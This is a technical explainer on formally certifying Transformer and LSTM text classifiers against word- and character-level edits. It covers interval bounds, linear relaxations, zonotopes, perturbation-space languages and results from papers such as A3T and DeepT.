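# Certifying Transformer language models against arbitrary text edits, and the problem of position encodings

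## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier proves

A robustness certificate for a text classifier is a proof that the classifier gives the correct label to a text and to every edited version of it in some defined set. The set might hold every version with up to two words swapped for synonyms, or every version with one word duplicated. The main technique came to language from image recognition, where an edit changes pixel values but not the size of the picture. Inserting or deleting a word changes the length of a text and moves every later word to a new position, and Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use each word's position in their computation. Most certificates for Transformers cover only edits that leave the number of words unchanged.

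The edits look harmless but can change a classifier's prediction. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) gives two examples from SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. An ordinarily trained model correctly classified "this is pretty dicey material ." as negative, but classified it as positive after "is" was replaced with "becomes" and both "pretty" and the full stop were doubled. In a longer negative review, replacing "astonishing lack" with "astounding absence" also flipped the prediction, without changing the review's length.

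Larger models have the same weakness. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) shows language models losing a correct answer to a multiple-choice question after a doubled space, which lengthens the token sequence, and after a swap of two easily confused words, which can leave the length unchanged. Tran picked those cases by hand from a study still under way, so they don't show how often this happens. In the same work, the word swap hardly moved average accuracy on any model, yet it changed around fifty answers on each, some for the worse and some for the better. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that meaning-preserving edits shift both the scores and the rankings of current open-weight and commercial models.

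### From a worst-case loss to a proof

Write $x$ for the input text, $y$ for its correct label and $S(x)$ for the perturbation space, the set of all strings into which someone may edit $x$. The unedited $x$ belongs to the set too. Zhang and colleagues build $S$ from small match-and-replace rules, each with a budget $\delta$, the maximum number of times the rule may fire on one input. A classifier $F$ is S-robust on $(x, y)$ when

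$$F(z) = y \quad \text{for every } z \in S(x).$$

The definition requires the correct label, so a classifier that mislabels the original sentence is not S-robust on it, even if no allowed edit changes its answer.

Checking every $z$ would show whether the prediction can change, but the sets are enormous. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows every word of a film review to change to a similar word. The median review in its IMDB dataset has $10^{31}$ possible versions, and the worst case has $10^{271}$.

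The way round this is to turn the question into one about a single number. Take a loss $L(z, y)$ that is negative when the classifier labels $z$ correctly and positive when it does not. With two labels, the wrong label's score minus the right label's score will do. Then $F$ is S-robust exactly when the worst loss over the whole set is negative:

$$\max_{z \in S(x)} L(z, y) < 0.$$

A verifier can prove robustness by finding an upper bound $U$ on that maximum, without computing the maximum itself. If $U < 0$, every $z$ in $S(x)$ has a negative loss, and the proof is complete. If $U \geq 0$, the result is inconclusive, because some edit may fool the classifier or $U$ may be too far above the maximum.

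*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), calls a verifier "complete" if its failure to find a proof guarantees that a counterexample exists. Complete verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, which in practice limits it to small ones. Nearly all the methods that matter for text are incomplete, meaning that they can prove robustness but cannot refute it.

The certificate also depends on the unproved assumption that every string in $S(x)$ deserves the label $y$. People choose which edits to allow, and they sometimes include edits that change the correct label. Tran asked a language model to judge whether edited texts still meant the same as the originals. Formatting changes passed every time, but word-level edits, which include synonyms, typos and dropped stop words, passed 74% of the time. The language model can misjudge edits, but if $S(x)$ did contain bad synonyms,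 a certificate would prove that the classifier ignores differences it should notice.

### Three accuracies and the gaps between them

A certificate concerns one input. To describe a whole model, researchers count over a test set, and they count in three ways:

- **Certified accuracy** is the share of test inputs for which the verifier finds a proof.
- **Exhaustive accuracy** is the share on which the model is in fact S-robust, established by trying every string in $S(x)$.
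- **Attack accuracy** is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack has searched for a failure.

A sound proof exists only where the model is robust, so certified accuracy is at most exhaustive accuracy. A model that is right on every string in the set is also right on the few strings an attack tries, so exhaustive accuracy is at most attack accuracy. Li and colleagues describe attack and verification as approaching the true value from two sides.

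Zhang and colleagues measured all three on SST2 for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They allowed edits that duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms. They attacked the model using HotFlip, which has full access to it, and tested the model on HotFlip's five best edits and on the original text. The figures are percentages.

| How they trained the model | Plain accuracy | Attack accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy | Certified accuracy |
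|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6 | 64.0 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| Extra random edits | 84.7 | 70.2 | 61.5 | 0.3 |
| Extra HotFlip edits | 82.5 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| Certified training | 80.2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |

The gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model is robust but the verifier cannot prove it. It measures how loose the verifier is on that model. For the ordinary model, the gap is 54.6 points. More than half the test sentences are safe from every allowed edit, but the verifier can prove this for only one in two hundred. A certified accuracy near zero is therefore no evidence that a model is fragile.

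The gap between attack accuracy and exhaustive accuracy measures the failures that the attack missed, and it can make attack accuracy badly misleading. The model trained on HotFlip edits has higher attack accuracy than the certified model, 75.9 against 70.0, but lower exhaustive accuracy, 62.0 against 64.0. It had learned to withstand the edits HotFlip finds, which is easier than withstanding every allowed edit.

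Exhaustive accuracy is the best figure to have, but it can't always be computed. Zhang and colleagues kept the certified model fixed and raised both budgets together. At budgets of 1, 2 and 3, certified accuracy was 3.6, 8.6 and 12.4 points below exhaustive accuracy. They could not compute exhaustive accuracy at larger budgets. At a budget of 5, where a single sentence can have about $10^{10}$ versions, they certified 41.7% of the test set, and the model still classified 67.6% correctly under the HotFlip attack. Exhaustive accuracy lies somewhere between those two figures.

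This assumes a deterministic verifier, which never certifies an input on which the model is not robust. Other methods give statistical guarantees. Li and colleagues define these as methods that reject a non-robust input with high probability, such as 99.9%, where the probability comes from the method's own random sampling. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote, is one example. On IMDB with up to two synonyms, a smoothing method named SAFER certified 86.7% of reviews at a 1% significance level, compared with 79.6% for the deterministic method of Zhang and colleagues. They rightly warn against ranking the two methods on these numbers, because SAFER's guarantee is weaker.

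### Interval bounds

A verifier needs to compute $U$ without checking every string. Of the common methods, interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least compute. It replaces each number inside the network with a lower and an upper limit, then carries these limits through each layer to the output. Research on the method continues, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) examines how to evaluate networks trained with it.

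The limits start at the words, which the network receives as vectors of numbers called embeddings. In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, "movie" has the one-number embedding 0.1 and "film" has 0.15, so the interval $[0.1, 0.15]$ covers both words and all the values in between, which belong to no word. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, each with its own interval. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains everything the model can reach and possibly more.

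Each operation in the network then needs a bounding rule, which takes intervals for the inputs and returns an interval certain to contain the output. A small invented network shows the rules at work. Let a text have two words, each with two allowed forms. The first word contributes a number $u$, either $-1$ or $2$. The second contributes $v$, either $1$ or $3$. The network computes

$$m = 2 + u + v - \mathrm{ReLU}(uv),$$

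where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. A positive $m$ means that the correct label wins. The verifier starts from $u \in [-1, 2]$ and $v \in [1, 3]$.

1. For the sum, add the lower limits and add the upper limits: $u + v \in [0, 5]$.
2. For the product, the extremes must occur at one of the four corners, here $-1$, $-3$, $2$ and $6$, so $uv \in [-3, 6]$. Jia and colleagues introduced this rule to handle LSTMs and attention.
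3. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so apply it to both limits: $\mathrm{ReLU}(uv) \in [0, 6]$.
4. For the subtraction, pair the lowest first term with the highest second term and the reverse: $m \in [2 + 0 - 6,\; 2 + 5 - 0] = [-4, 7]$.

The lower limit is negative, so there is no certificate. But only four strings exist, with $m$ values of 2, 4, 3 and 1, and the classifier is right on all of them.

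Reaching $-4$ would require $u + v = 0$, which means $u = -1$ and $v = 1$, and also $uv = 6$, which means $u = 2$ and $v = 3$. No text can satisfy both conditions, but by step 4 the verifier has only two separate intervals and no record that they came from the same two words, so it must allow for the impossible combination. The intervals also include values between those of the actual words, but these don't cause the low bound here, because the smallest true $m$ over the full ranges of $u$ and $v$ is still 1.

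Verification researchers call this the dependency problem. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) works through a five-neuron steering network whose output must stay below 20. Plain intervals give $[0, 22]$, so the check fails, although the real range is $[6, 16]$. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a simpler example. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, interval arithmetic bounds $x + (-x)$ by $[-1, 1]$, although the sum is always 0. Linear bounds and zonotopes keep some of the relations between variables that intervals lose, but they take more computation.

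Another important operation for text is the join of two intervals, which is the smallest interval that contains both. For example, the join of $[1, 2]$ and $[10, 12]$ is $[1, 12]$. A verifier can use joins to merge the internal states that different edits lead to, and carry one interval forward instead of many. Joining loses precision, because the verifier now counts values such as 5 as reachable even though they were in neither interval.

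Certified training makes these loose bounds usable by changing the network to suit them. Robust training tries to minimise the worst-case loss, which is too hard to compute exactly. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on this loss, given by the worst edit an attack found, while certified training minimises an upper bound computed by the verifier. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) compute this upper bound by setting the correct label's score to its lower limit and every other score to its upper limit, then applying the usual training loss. They mix the result with the ordinary loss, whose weight falls from 1 to 0.25 during training. Jia and colleagues also make training harder gradually, by widening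 the intervals from zero to full size. In the LSTM experiment above, certified training raised certified accuracy from 0.5% to 55.4% and lowered plain accuracy by 4.4 points. Exhaustive accuracy rose by only 8.9 points, so most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from the network being easier to verify.

### What an LSTM remembers and what attention looks up

How well such bounds work depends on how a network passes information from word to word. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network. It reads tokens in order, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and after each token it updates a state, a vector of fixed size:

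$$h_i = \mathrm{LSTM}(x_i, h_{i-1}), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

A classifier can then compute its answer from the final state. Word order needs no special treatment because the network processes the words in order.

A Transformer has no built-in order, so its designers add one. In the simplest scheme the model keeps a vector $p_i$ for each position $i$, the position encoding, and adds it to the token's embedding $t_i$, which gives $e_i = t_i + p_i$. Three learned matrices then turn each $e_i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, roughly how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which makes them positive weights that sum to one. The output for token $n$ is the weighted average of the values. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024), in *A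 One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, write it as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, \frac{e^{q_n k_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_n k_j}}.$$

The sums stop at $n$, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. This is causal attention, which decoder-only models such as GPT-3 use. In encoders such as BERT, every token attends to the whole text.

Suppose a token's query gives scores of $0$ and $\ln 3$ against two keys. The exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are ¼ and ¾, and values of 8 and 4 average to 5. Now suppose we insert an earlier token with a score of $\ln 4$ and a value of 0, ignoring for now that the insertion also shifts positions. The original weights fall to ⅛ and ⅜, even though those two tokens are unchanged. The new token has a weight of ½, and the output drops to 2.5.

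Interval bounds on attention weights are loose because they limit each weight separately, although the weights must sum to 1. The rule of Jia and colleagues finds a token's largest possible weight by setting its own score to the upper limit and all other scores to their lower limits. If there are two tokens, both with scores in $[0, 1]$, the rule gives each weight an upper limit of 0.73, so the two limits sum to 1.46.

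The larger difference is how much a verifier has to store. Once it has an interval for an LSTM's state after "to the", it can discard both words, because everything later in the sentence depends on them only through that state. It can't discard them in a Transformer, because attention uses the keys and values of "to" and "the" again at each later word. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this cross-position dependency and counts it among the main obstacles to verifying Transformers, even for edits that don't change the text's length. The direct remedy is to store the queries, keys and values of all earlier tokens, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this multiplies the memory an LSTM verifier would need by a factor that grows with the length of the text.

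## Writing perturbations as programs of string edits

A proof about every string in $S(x)$ needs an exact description of $S(x)$. The description must be short even when the set is enormous, and a verifier must be able to use it without listing the strings. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) proposed a small language for writing such descriptions. The same researchers later reused the language for LSTMs and Transformers.

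The basic unit is a string transformation, a pair $T = (\varphi, f)$. The match function $\varphi$ takes a substring and returns 1 if the rule may edit it and 0 otherwise. The replace function $f$ takes a matching substring and returns the set of strings that may stand in its place. A perturbation space is a list of transformations with budgets:

$$S = \{(T_1, \delta_1), \ldots, (T_n, \delta_n)\}.$$

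Each member of $S(x)$ is the result of choosing non-overlapping matching substrings of $x$, using each $T_i$ at most $\delta_i$ times, and replacing them all at once. Choosing none returns $x$ itself.

Because the replacements happen in parallel, rules apply only to the original text, not to each other's output. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "This house is nice", one rule that turns "nice" into "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and another that swaps two adjacent vowels. With a budget of 1 each, the rules produce six strings, since either "house" or "huose" can appear with any of the three adjectives. The swap can't apply to the "ea" in "pleasant", because those letters weren't in the input.

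### Nine strings from three words

The later papers use the phrase "to the movie" as their running example. One rule deletes "to" or "the", and the other replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies". Each rule has a budget of 1. The table lists the whole perturbation space, grouped by exactly how many times each rule is applied.

| Deletions | Substitutions | Strings | Words in each |
|---|---|---|---|
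| 0 | 0 | to the movie | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | the movie; to movie | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | to the film; to the movies | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | the film; the movies; to film; to movies | 2 |

In their LSTM paper, Zhang and colleagues use this split for every perturbation space. A rule with budget $\delta_i$ can be applied $0, 1, \ldots, \delta_i$ times, so there are $\prod_i (\delta_i + 1)$ exact-use cases, or four in this example.

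All strings within a case have the same length, because the LSTM paper restricts the language to rules that replace a substring of fixed length $s_i$ with strings of fixed length $t_i$. If rule $i$ fires exactly $k_i$ times, the new text has $|x| + \sum_i k_i (t_i - s_i)$ words. The recursion that certifies LSTMs relies on these fixed lengths to track which original word it has reached at each step.

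There are far fewer cases than strings. If a rule matches $m$ separate places and offers $r$ replacements at each, a budget of $\delta$ gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\delta} \binom{m}{k} r^k$$

strings, provided that they all differ. In the example each rule gives $1 + 2 = 3$ options, and $3 \times 3 = 9$. Raising the deletion budget to 2 adds "movie", "film" and "movies", for a total of 12. Raising the substitution budget adds nothing, because "movie" occurs only once.

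For a longer text, suppose all the words differ, each has one synonym, and the budgets allow two duplicated words and two synonyms. Ten words then have 2,181 versions and twenty have 36,711. Doubling the length multiplies the count by about $2^4$, because up to four edits can each be made in twice as many places. If both budgets are 3, the twenty words have 1,163,031 versions. Without budgets, each word has three options (keep it, double it or replace it), so there are $3^{20}$ versions, or about 3.5 billion.

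The number of edited versions of a text depends more on how many places a rule matches than on the text's length. For a sentence of 56 tokens, Zhang and colleagues count at most 68,002 versions with up to four stop words deleted and two synonyms substituted. For a text of 300 characters with up to four characters deleted and one typing error, they count 20,252,321,116. They could not measure exhaustive accuracy on sets of that size, so in their character-level tests on news articles they allowed edits only in the first 30 or 35 characters.

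### The standard edits

Most experiments combine a few simple transformations. The first three below act on words, the last two on characters.

| Transformation | What it matches | What it puts there | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a stop word | "and", "the", "a", "to" or "of" | nothing | −1 |
| Duplicate a word | any word | the word twice | +1 |
| Substitute a synonym | a word with a listed synonym | the synonym | 0 |
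| Insert a typing error | any character | the character, then one of its neighbours on the keyboard | +1 |
| Swap | two adjacent characters | the same two, reversed | 0 |

The language expresses an insertion as a replacement that keeps the matched text and adds something beside it, as duplication does. A swap matches two symbols together, so no other rule can edit either of them. The synonyms come from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and each word may change only to its closest synonym with the same part of speech.

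Rules can also cover phrases. For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues wrote rules by hand after looking through frequent word sequences in the training data. One rule replaces "this is" with "it 's" or the reverse, another deletes "one of" from "one of the most", and a third doubles a question or exclamation mark. The deletion rule makes the edit depend on nearby words by matching the whole phrase and replacing it with "the most".

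### Balls around embeddings and balls of edits

Much of the earlier work on Transformers describes perturbations as a ball around each word's embedding, containing every vector within some distance of the original. Zhang and colleagues object that such a ball captures only word substitutions. A ball around the three vectors of "to the movie" contains only triples of vectors, so it can't contain "the movie", which has two. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) add in *RS-Del*, a paper on certifying malware detectors, that the ball is a poor choice even among texts of equal length, because it excludes sequences that are slightly misaligned with the original. For example, deleting the first word of a sentence and adding one at the end changes the word at nearly every position.

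A ball also fits a list of synonyms poorly. In the earlier example, "movie" is at 0.1 and "film" is at 0.15, so a ball centred on "movie" must cover $[0.05, 0.15]$ to reach "film". Half of that range lies on the side away from "film", and the ball includes any other word that lies there, whatever its meaning.

The edit-distance ball of radius $r$ around $x$ contains every string reachable from $x$ by at most $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions, so its members can differ in length. The edits can add or remove any word. With a vocabulary of $V$ words, the ball of radius 1 around "to the movie" has $7V - 2$ members, or 349,998 for a vocabulary of 50,000. These include "to the dentist" and "not the movie", but only five of the nine strings in the table, because the four with both edits are at distance 2.

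Every program of fixed-length rules fits inside some edit-distance ball. Replacing $s$ words with $t$ words takes at most $\max(s, t)$ single-word edits, so a radius of $\sum_i \delta_i \max(s_i, t_i)$ is enough. A certificate for that ball would cover the program too, but it's much harder to get, because the classifier must also withstand all the edits in the ball that the program doesn't allow.

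The language could nearly express such a ball with rules that replace any word by any other, but interval bounds would then be useless. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that the interval at each position would have to span the whole vocabulary, so the intervals together would admit every sentence of the same length as the input. Verifiers of this kind therefore use short synonym lists. Certificates for edit-distance balls use other techniques, based on random deletion and on Lipschitz bounds.

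The better description depends on the task. In malware detection, Huang and colleagues treat edit distance as a reasonable proxy for the effort an attack takes, and the attacker's edits leave the program malicious. In sentiment classification, one word can reverse the correct label. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) certify text classifiers against arbitrary word edits, and their accuracy on unedited text fell most for film reviews. They suggest that the presence or absence of single words such as "not" may be the reason. A classifier whose output stays the same under every one-word edit cannot respond when "not" is added or removed.

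The list of rules has the opposite weakness, since it can leave out edits an attacker would make. *CERT-ED* points out that a certificate covering only substitutions no longer holds once an attacker inserts a single word. The same is true of a certificate for a program if no rule allows the inserted word.

### Training on a space that is part searched and part bounded

Zhang and colleagues designed the language for a training method, A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training). A search for adversarial edits can handle any transformation, but the interval bounds available in 2020 required all the strings to have the same length. A3T therefore divides the transformations between the two methods. In the main experiments, it uses the bounds for substitutions and the search for everything else.

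For each training text, A3T does the following:

1. Search the strings that the searched transformations can produce, by HotFlip or by trying them all, and keep the two with the highest loss.
2. Around each of those two, compute an over-approximation of everything the bounded transformations can do to it.
3. Carry both over-approximations through the network, take the larger upper bound on the loss, and train against it, mixed with the ordinary loss.

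Step 2 uses the rule against overlapping edits. For example, suppose the string is "ab", the rule can change "a" to "z" or "b" to "g", and the budget is 2. If "ab" is at the point $(0,0)$, the first change might move it to $(1,0)$ and the second to $(0,1)$. A3T computes only these single edits and multiplies each displacement by the budget, which gives $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The string with both edits, "zg", is at $(1,1)$, halfway between those two points, so the triangle they form with $(0,0)$ contains it. This works in general because edits to separate places add up as vectors. It fails for a deletion because a string of three embeddings can't be subtracted from a string of two.

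On SST2, with up to two stop words deleted, two words duplicated and two synonyms substituted, A3T raised exhaustive accuracy from 42.4% to 59.8%, compared with 51.0% for training on HotFlip edits alone. Plain accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.7%. These results use full enumeration in step 1, which is practical only when the searched part is small. The method also needs a network whose first layer is linear or convolutional, which rules out LSTMs. Certified LSTMs later did better on two of the same perturbation spaces.

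A3T gives no certificate, because the number it computes may be above or below the true worst loss. For example, if the search handles the deletion in "to the movie" and keeps "the movie" and "to movie", the bounds cover the six two-word strings but not "to the film" or "to the movies", and the classifier could mislabel either. A negative result would prove the label only for those six strings. Bounding the substitutions around every possible deletion would cover the missing strings, but it would require enumerating all the deletions.

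### What "arbitrary" leaves out

The LSTM and Transformer papers both claim to certify against "arbitrary" transformations or perturbation spaces. The word is fair as a contrast with other work, since the table of methods in the survey *NLP Verification* (2024) lists word substitution as the only edit for several systems. But the language can express only a finite set of local replacements, which excludes several common ways of rewording a text.

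Free paraphrase is the clearest example of a perturbation that is hard to write as string edits. A rule could match an entire sentence and replace it with a list of paraphrases, but someone would have to write the list, and the certificate would not cover any paraphrase missing from it. Sixteen of the rewrites in Tran's catalogue use a language model because no deterministic rule can produce them. *The King is Naked* (2021) observes that most robustness research on language deals with minor changes to a text, mainly because more demanding test sets are hard to generate automatically.

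The language also can't link edits that are far apart, because the match function checks only the substring it may replace. For example, changing "the movie" to "the movies" and, twenty words later, "it is" to "they are" takes two edits that must happen together or not at all. A single rule could match the whole stretch, but because rules match fixed lengths, each distance would need its own rule, and no other rule could edit the words in between.

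The longest string in a space has $|x| + \sum_i \delta_i \max(t_i - s_i, 0)$ words, so no such space covers an attacker who can paste in a paragraph of any length. In the fixed-length version, replacing "film" with either "movie" or "motion picture" takes two rules, because the replacements differ in length. Each rule has its own budget, so a text that mentions "film" twice could change in both places even if whoever wrote the rules meant to allow only one change. A certificate for this larger space would still be valid, but it would be harder to obtain than necessary.

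The experiments cover less than the language does. Zhang and colleagues tested their Transformer verifier on one space, with two duplications and two synonyms.

### Whether the edits preserve meaning

The language has no check that an edit is harmless. In one SST2 example from the 2020 paper, the synonym rule turns "a dream cast of solid female talent" into "a dreaming casting of solid female talent", and an ordinarily trained model's prediction changes from positive to negative. The new phrase is barely English, but a reader would still call it praise, so the edit is a fair test of a sentiment classifier. Similarly, deleting "one of" from "one of the most moving films" makes the claim stronger but leaves it positive.

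Some edits on the standard list can change a sentence's meaning. Deleting the stop word "a" from "a few good scenes" leaves "few good scenes", which turns faint praise into a complaint. Doubling "not" in "not good" gives "not not good", which some readers will take as a typing error and others as a double negative. Narrower match functions can prevent such edits, for instance by leaving "a" alone before "few".

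## Bounding self-attention when the input length is fixed

Self-attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, whereas a feed-forward layer multiplies its uncertain input by weights that are fixed after training. Changing a word's embedding changes its query, key and value, so each score $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a sum of products of two unknowns. The softmax then divides one uncertain exponential by a sum of uncertain exponentials, and the resulting attention weight multiplies a value that is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues call this problem cross-nonlinearity, and it adds to the cross-position dependency described earlier.

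Interval bounds, which confine each neuron's value between two numbers, can handle each of these steps, but the dependency problem makes them loose. Linear relaxation instead bounds each neuron's value above and below by linear functions of the input.

### Planes above and below a product

Suppose $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. Over this box the graph of $xy$ is a saddle, and the verifier needs one flat plane below it and one above. Both come from multiplying two quantities that can't be negative. Since $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \geq 0$ and $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \geq 0$, rearranging gives

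$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\leq\; xy \;\leq\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Shi and colleagues use these two planes, and they prove that no other plane leaves a smaller average gap over the box.

The small network from the earlier interval example illustrates how planes improve on intervals. For $m = 2 + u + v - \mathrm{ReLU}(uv)$, with $u \in [-1, 2]$ and $v \in [1, 3]$, interval bounds gave only $m \geq -4$, although the true minimum is 1. The calculation with planes goes as follows.

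1. The upper plane gives $uv \leq 3u - v + 3$.
2. The product lies in $[-3, 6]$. On that range ReLU stays below the straight line through its two endpoints, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(uv) \leq \tfrac{2}{3}uv + 2$.
3. Substituting both gives $m \geq -u + \tfrac{5}{3}v - 2$.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at $u = 2$, $v = 1$, where it equals $-\tfrac{7}{3}$, or about $-2.33$.

This is closer to the true value than $-4$, but it still isn't a certificate. Because $u$ and $v$ stay in the formula until the last step, terms that depend on the same word can partly cancel.

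Both planes above start from the side of the box where $x = l_x$. Starting from $x = u_x$ gives another pair, whose upper plane is $l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$. Its average gap is the same, a quarter of the box's area. In the example, this plane gives $uv \leq u + 2v - 2$, and then $m \geq (u - v + 4)/3$, whose minimum is 0. Two planes that are equally tight over the box can lead to quite different bounds on the output. Six years later, this observation became the starting point for a better verifier.

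### Forward through attention, backward everywhere else

Shi and colleagues published the first robustness verifier for Transformers. They choose a set $P$ of positions and let the embedding at each of them move by at most $\epsilon$, while all other embeddings stay put:

$$\mathbb{S}_\epsilon = \{X : \|x^{(r)} - x_0^{(r)}\|_p \leq \epsilon \text{ for } r \in P, \;\; x^{(i)} = x_0^{(i)} \text{ for } i \notin P\}.$$

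The norm $p$ may be 1, 2 or $\infty$. The certified radius is the largest $\epsilon$ for which the verifier finds a proof.

For feed-forward networks the usual way to carry linear bounds is backward. The verifier starts from the margin between the two labels and replaces each neuron with a linear function of the layer before it, until only the input is left. If the final lower bound has coefficients $\Lambda_r$ on the perturbed embedding $x^{(r)}$, its smallest value over the balls is

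$$-\epsilon \sum_{r \in P} \|\Lambda_r\|_q + (\text{value at the unperturbed text}), \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

Backward substitution is accurate because it adds up a neuron's contributions along different paths, which can cancel, before choosing between the neuron's upper and lower line. It takes a lot of computation in a Transformer because every output position of an attention layer depends on every input position. For $n$ tokens and $m$ sub-layers, the verifier needs on the order of $m^2 n^2$ coefficient matrices.

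Shi and colleagues therefore propagate bounds forward through self-attention. They write the queries, keys and values as linear functions of only the perturbed embeddings, usually one or two, and carry these functions through the scores, softmax and weighted average. When a later layer needs bounds, the backward pass stops at the nearest attention layer and uses that layer's linear functions to express the bounds directly in terms of the input. This cuts the number of matrices by a factor that grows with $n$.

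To bound the softmax, the verifier first bounds each exponential between two lines. The exponential curves upward, so the line through its endpoints is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. The sum of the exponentials goes into a denominator, so its lower bound must be positive for the reciprocal to have a finite upper bound. The tangent at the midpoint, otherwise the natural choice, can be negative. For a score $s$ in $[0, 4]$, it is $e^2(s - 1)$, which is $-7.4$ at $s = 0$. The verifier therefore moves the point of contact to the left until the line is positive across the whole interval. For $[0, 4]$, the line touches the curve at $s = 0.99$ and equals 0.027 at $s = 0$, where the true exponential is 1, so the bound is valid but very loose at that end.

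The experiments used sentiment classifiers with one to three layers and a simplified layer normalisation, trained from scratch on SST and on Yelp reviews. The table gives average radii in the $\ell_2$ norm when only one word's embedding can change. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the prediction, which the true radius can't exceed.

| Dataset and layers | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Nearest label-changing word |
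|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer divides the radius certified by interval bounds by between 300 and 1,400. Linear relaxation divides it by only about 1.4 to 3.2 per layer, but the loss compounds. On Yelp, the radius certified by linear relaxation falls from 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word to 7% as layers are added. That distance hardly changes with depth, so the shrinking radius probably reflects looser bounds more than weaker models. The averages come from only ten sentences per model, none longer than 32 words.

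Perturbing two words at once reduces the Yelp radius to 0.290 for the one-layer model and 0.035 for the three-layer model. Interval bounds again give two-word radii that are thousands to hundreds of millions of times smaller.

In a separate test on smaller one-word Yelp problems, propagating bounds forward everywhere took 12 seconds and certified an average $\ell_2$ radius of 0.599. Propagating them backward everywhere took 140 seconds and reached 0.947. The mixed scheme took 26 seconds and reached 0.946, so going forward through attention barely reduced the certified radius.

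Shi and colleagues also tested whether the certified radii reflect word importance, since the radius should be small at a word the model depends on heavily. They scored the words of 100 SST sentences by how far human sentiment labels put them from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2. The words ranked most important by certified radius averaged 0.57, against 0.47 for those ranked by gradients. The words ranked least important averaged 0.01, against 0.40 for gradients. The bounds were evidently tight enough on one-layer models to distinguish sentiment words such as "terrible" from neutral tokens such as full stops. The researchers left out pre-trained models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to verify tightly.

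### Zonotopes and the DeepT verifier

A zonotope describes all neurons jointly, with each neuron's value written as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols. Two neurons that depend on the same word contain the same symbols, so subtracting a neuron from itself gives exactly zero.

Ordinary zonotopes use symbols that each range over $[-1, 1]$ independently, which suits boxes but not balls. To contain an $\ell_2$ ball in 256 dimensions, a box must have corners 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, introduced the multi-norm zonotope to avoid this. A vector of neurons has the form

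$$c + A\varphi + B\varepsilon, \qquad \|\varphi\|_p \leq 1, \quad \varepsilon_j \in [-1, 1].$$

In the DeepT verifier, the symbols in $\varphi$ share one norm constraint, so $c + r\varphi$ exactly represents a ball of radius $r$ around an embedding $c$. The symbols in $\varepsilon$ account for errors that arise later in the network.

Linear layers map such a zonotope exactly. A dot product doesn't, because multiplying two expressions produces products of symbols. The rule is to keep the constant and linear parts and to replace everything quadratic with an interval, which becomes a new symbol. In the small network, $u = 0.5 + 1.5\varepsilon_1$ and $v = 2 + \varepsilon_2$, so

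$$uv = 1 + 3\varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_2 + 1.5\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2.$$

The last term lies in $[-1.5, 1.5]$, and the verifier replaces it with $1.5\varepsilon_3$. The range of $uv$ becomes $[-4, 6]$, which is wider than the $[-3, 6]$ from plain intervals, but the expression still keeps track of how the product depends on $u$ and $v$. With the usual zonotope rule for ReLU, the output bound is $m \geq -0.4$, compared with $-4$ for intervals.

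For the softmax, DeepT uses a rearranged formula that Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, describe in their review of earlier bounds. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_1}$ gives the weight of the first token as

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} e^{s_j - s_1}}.$$

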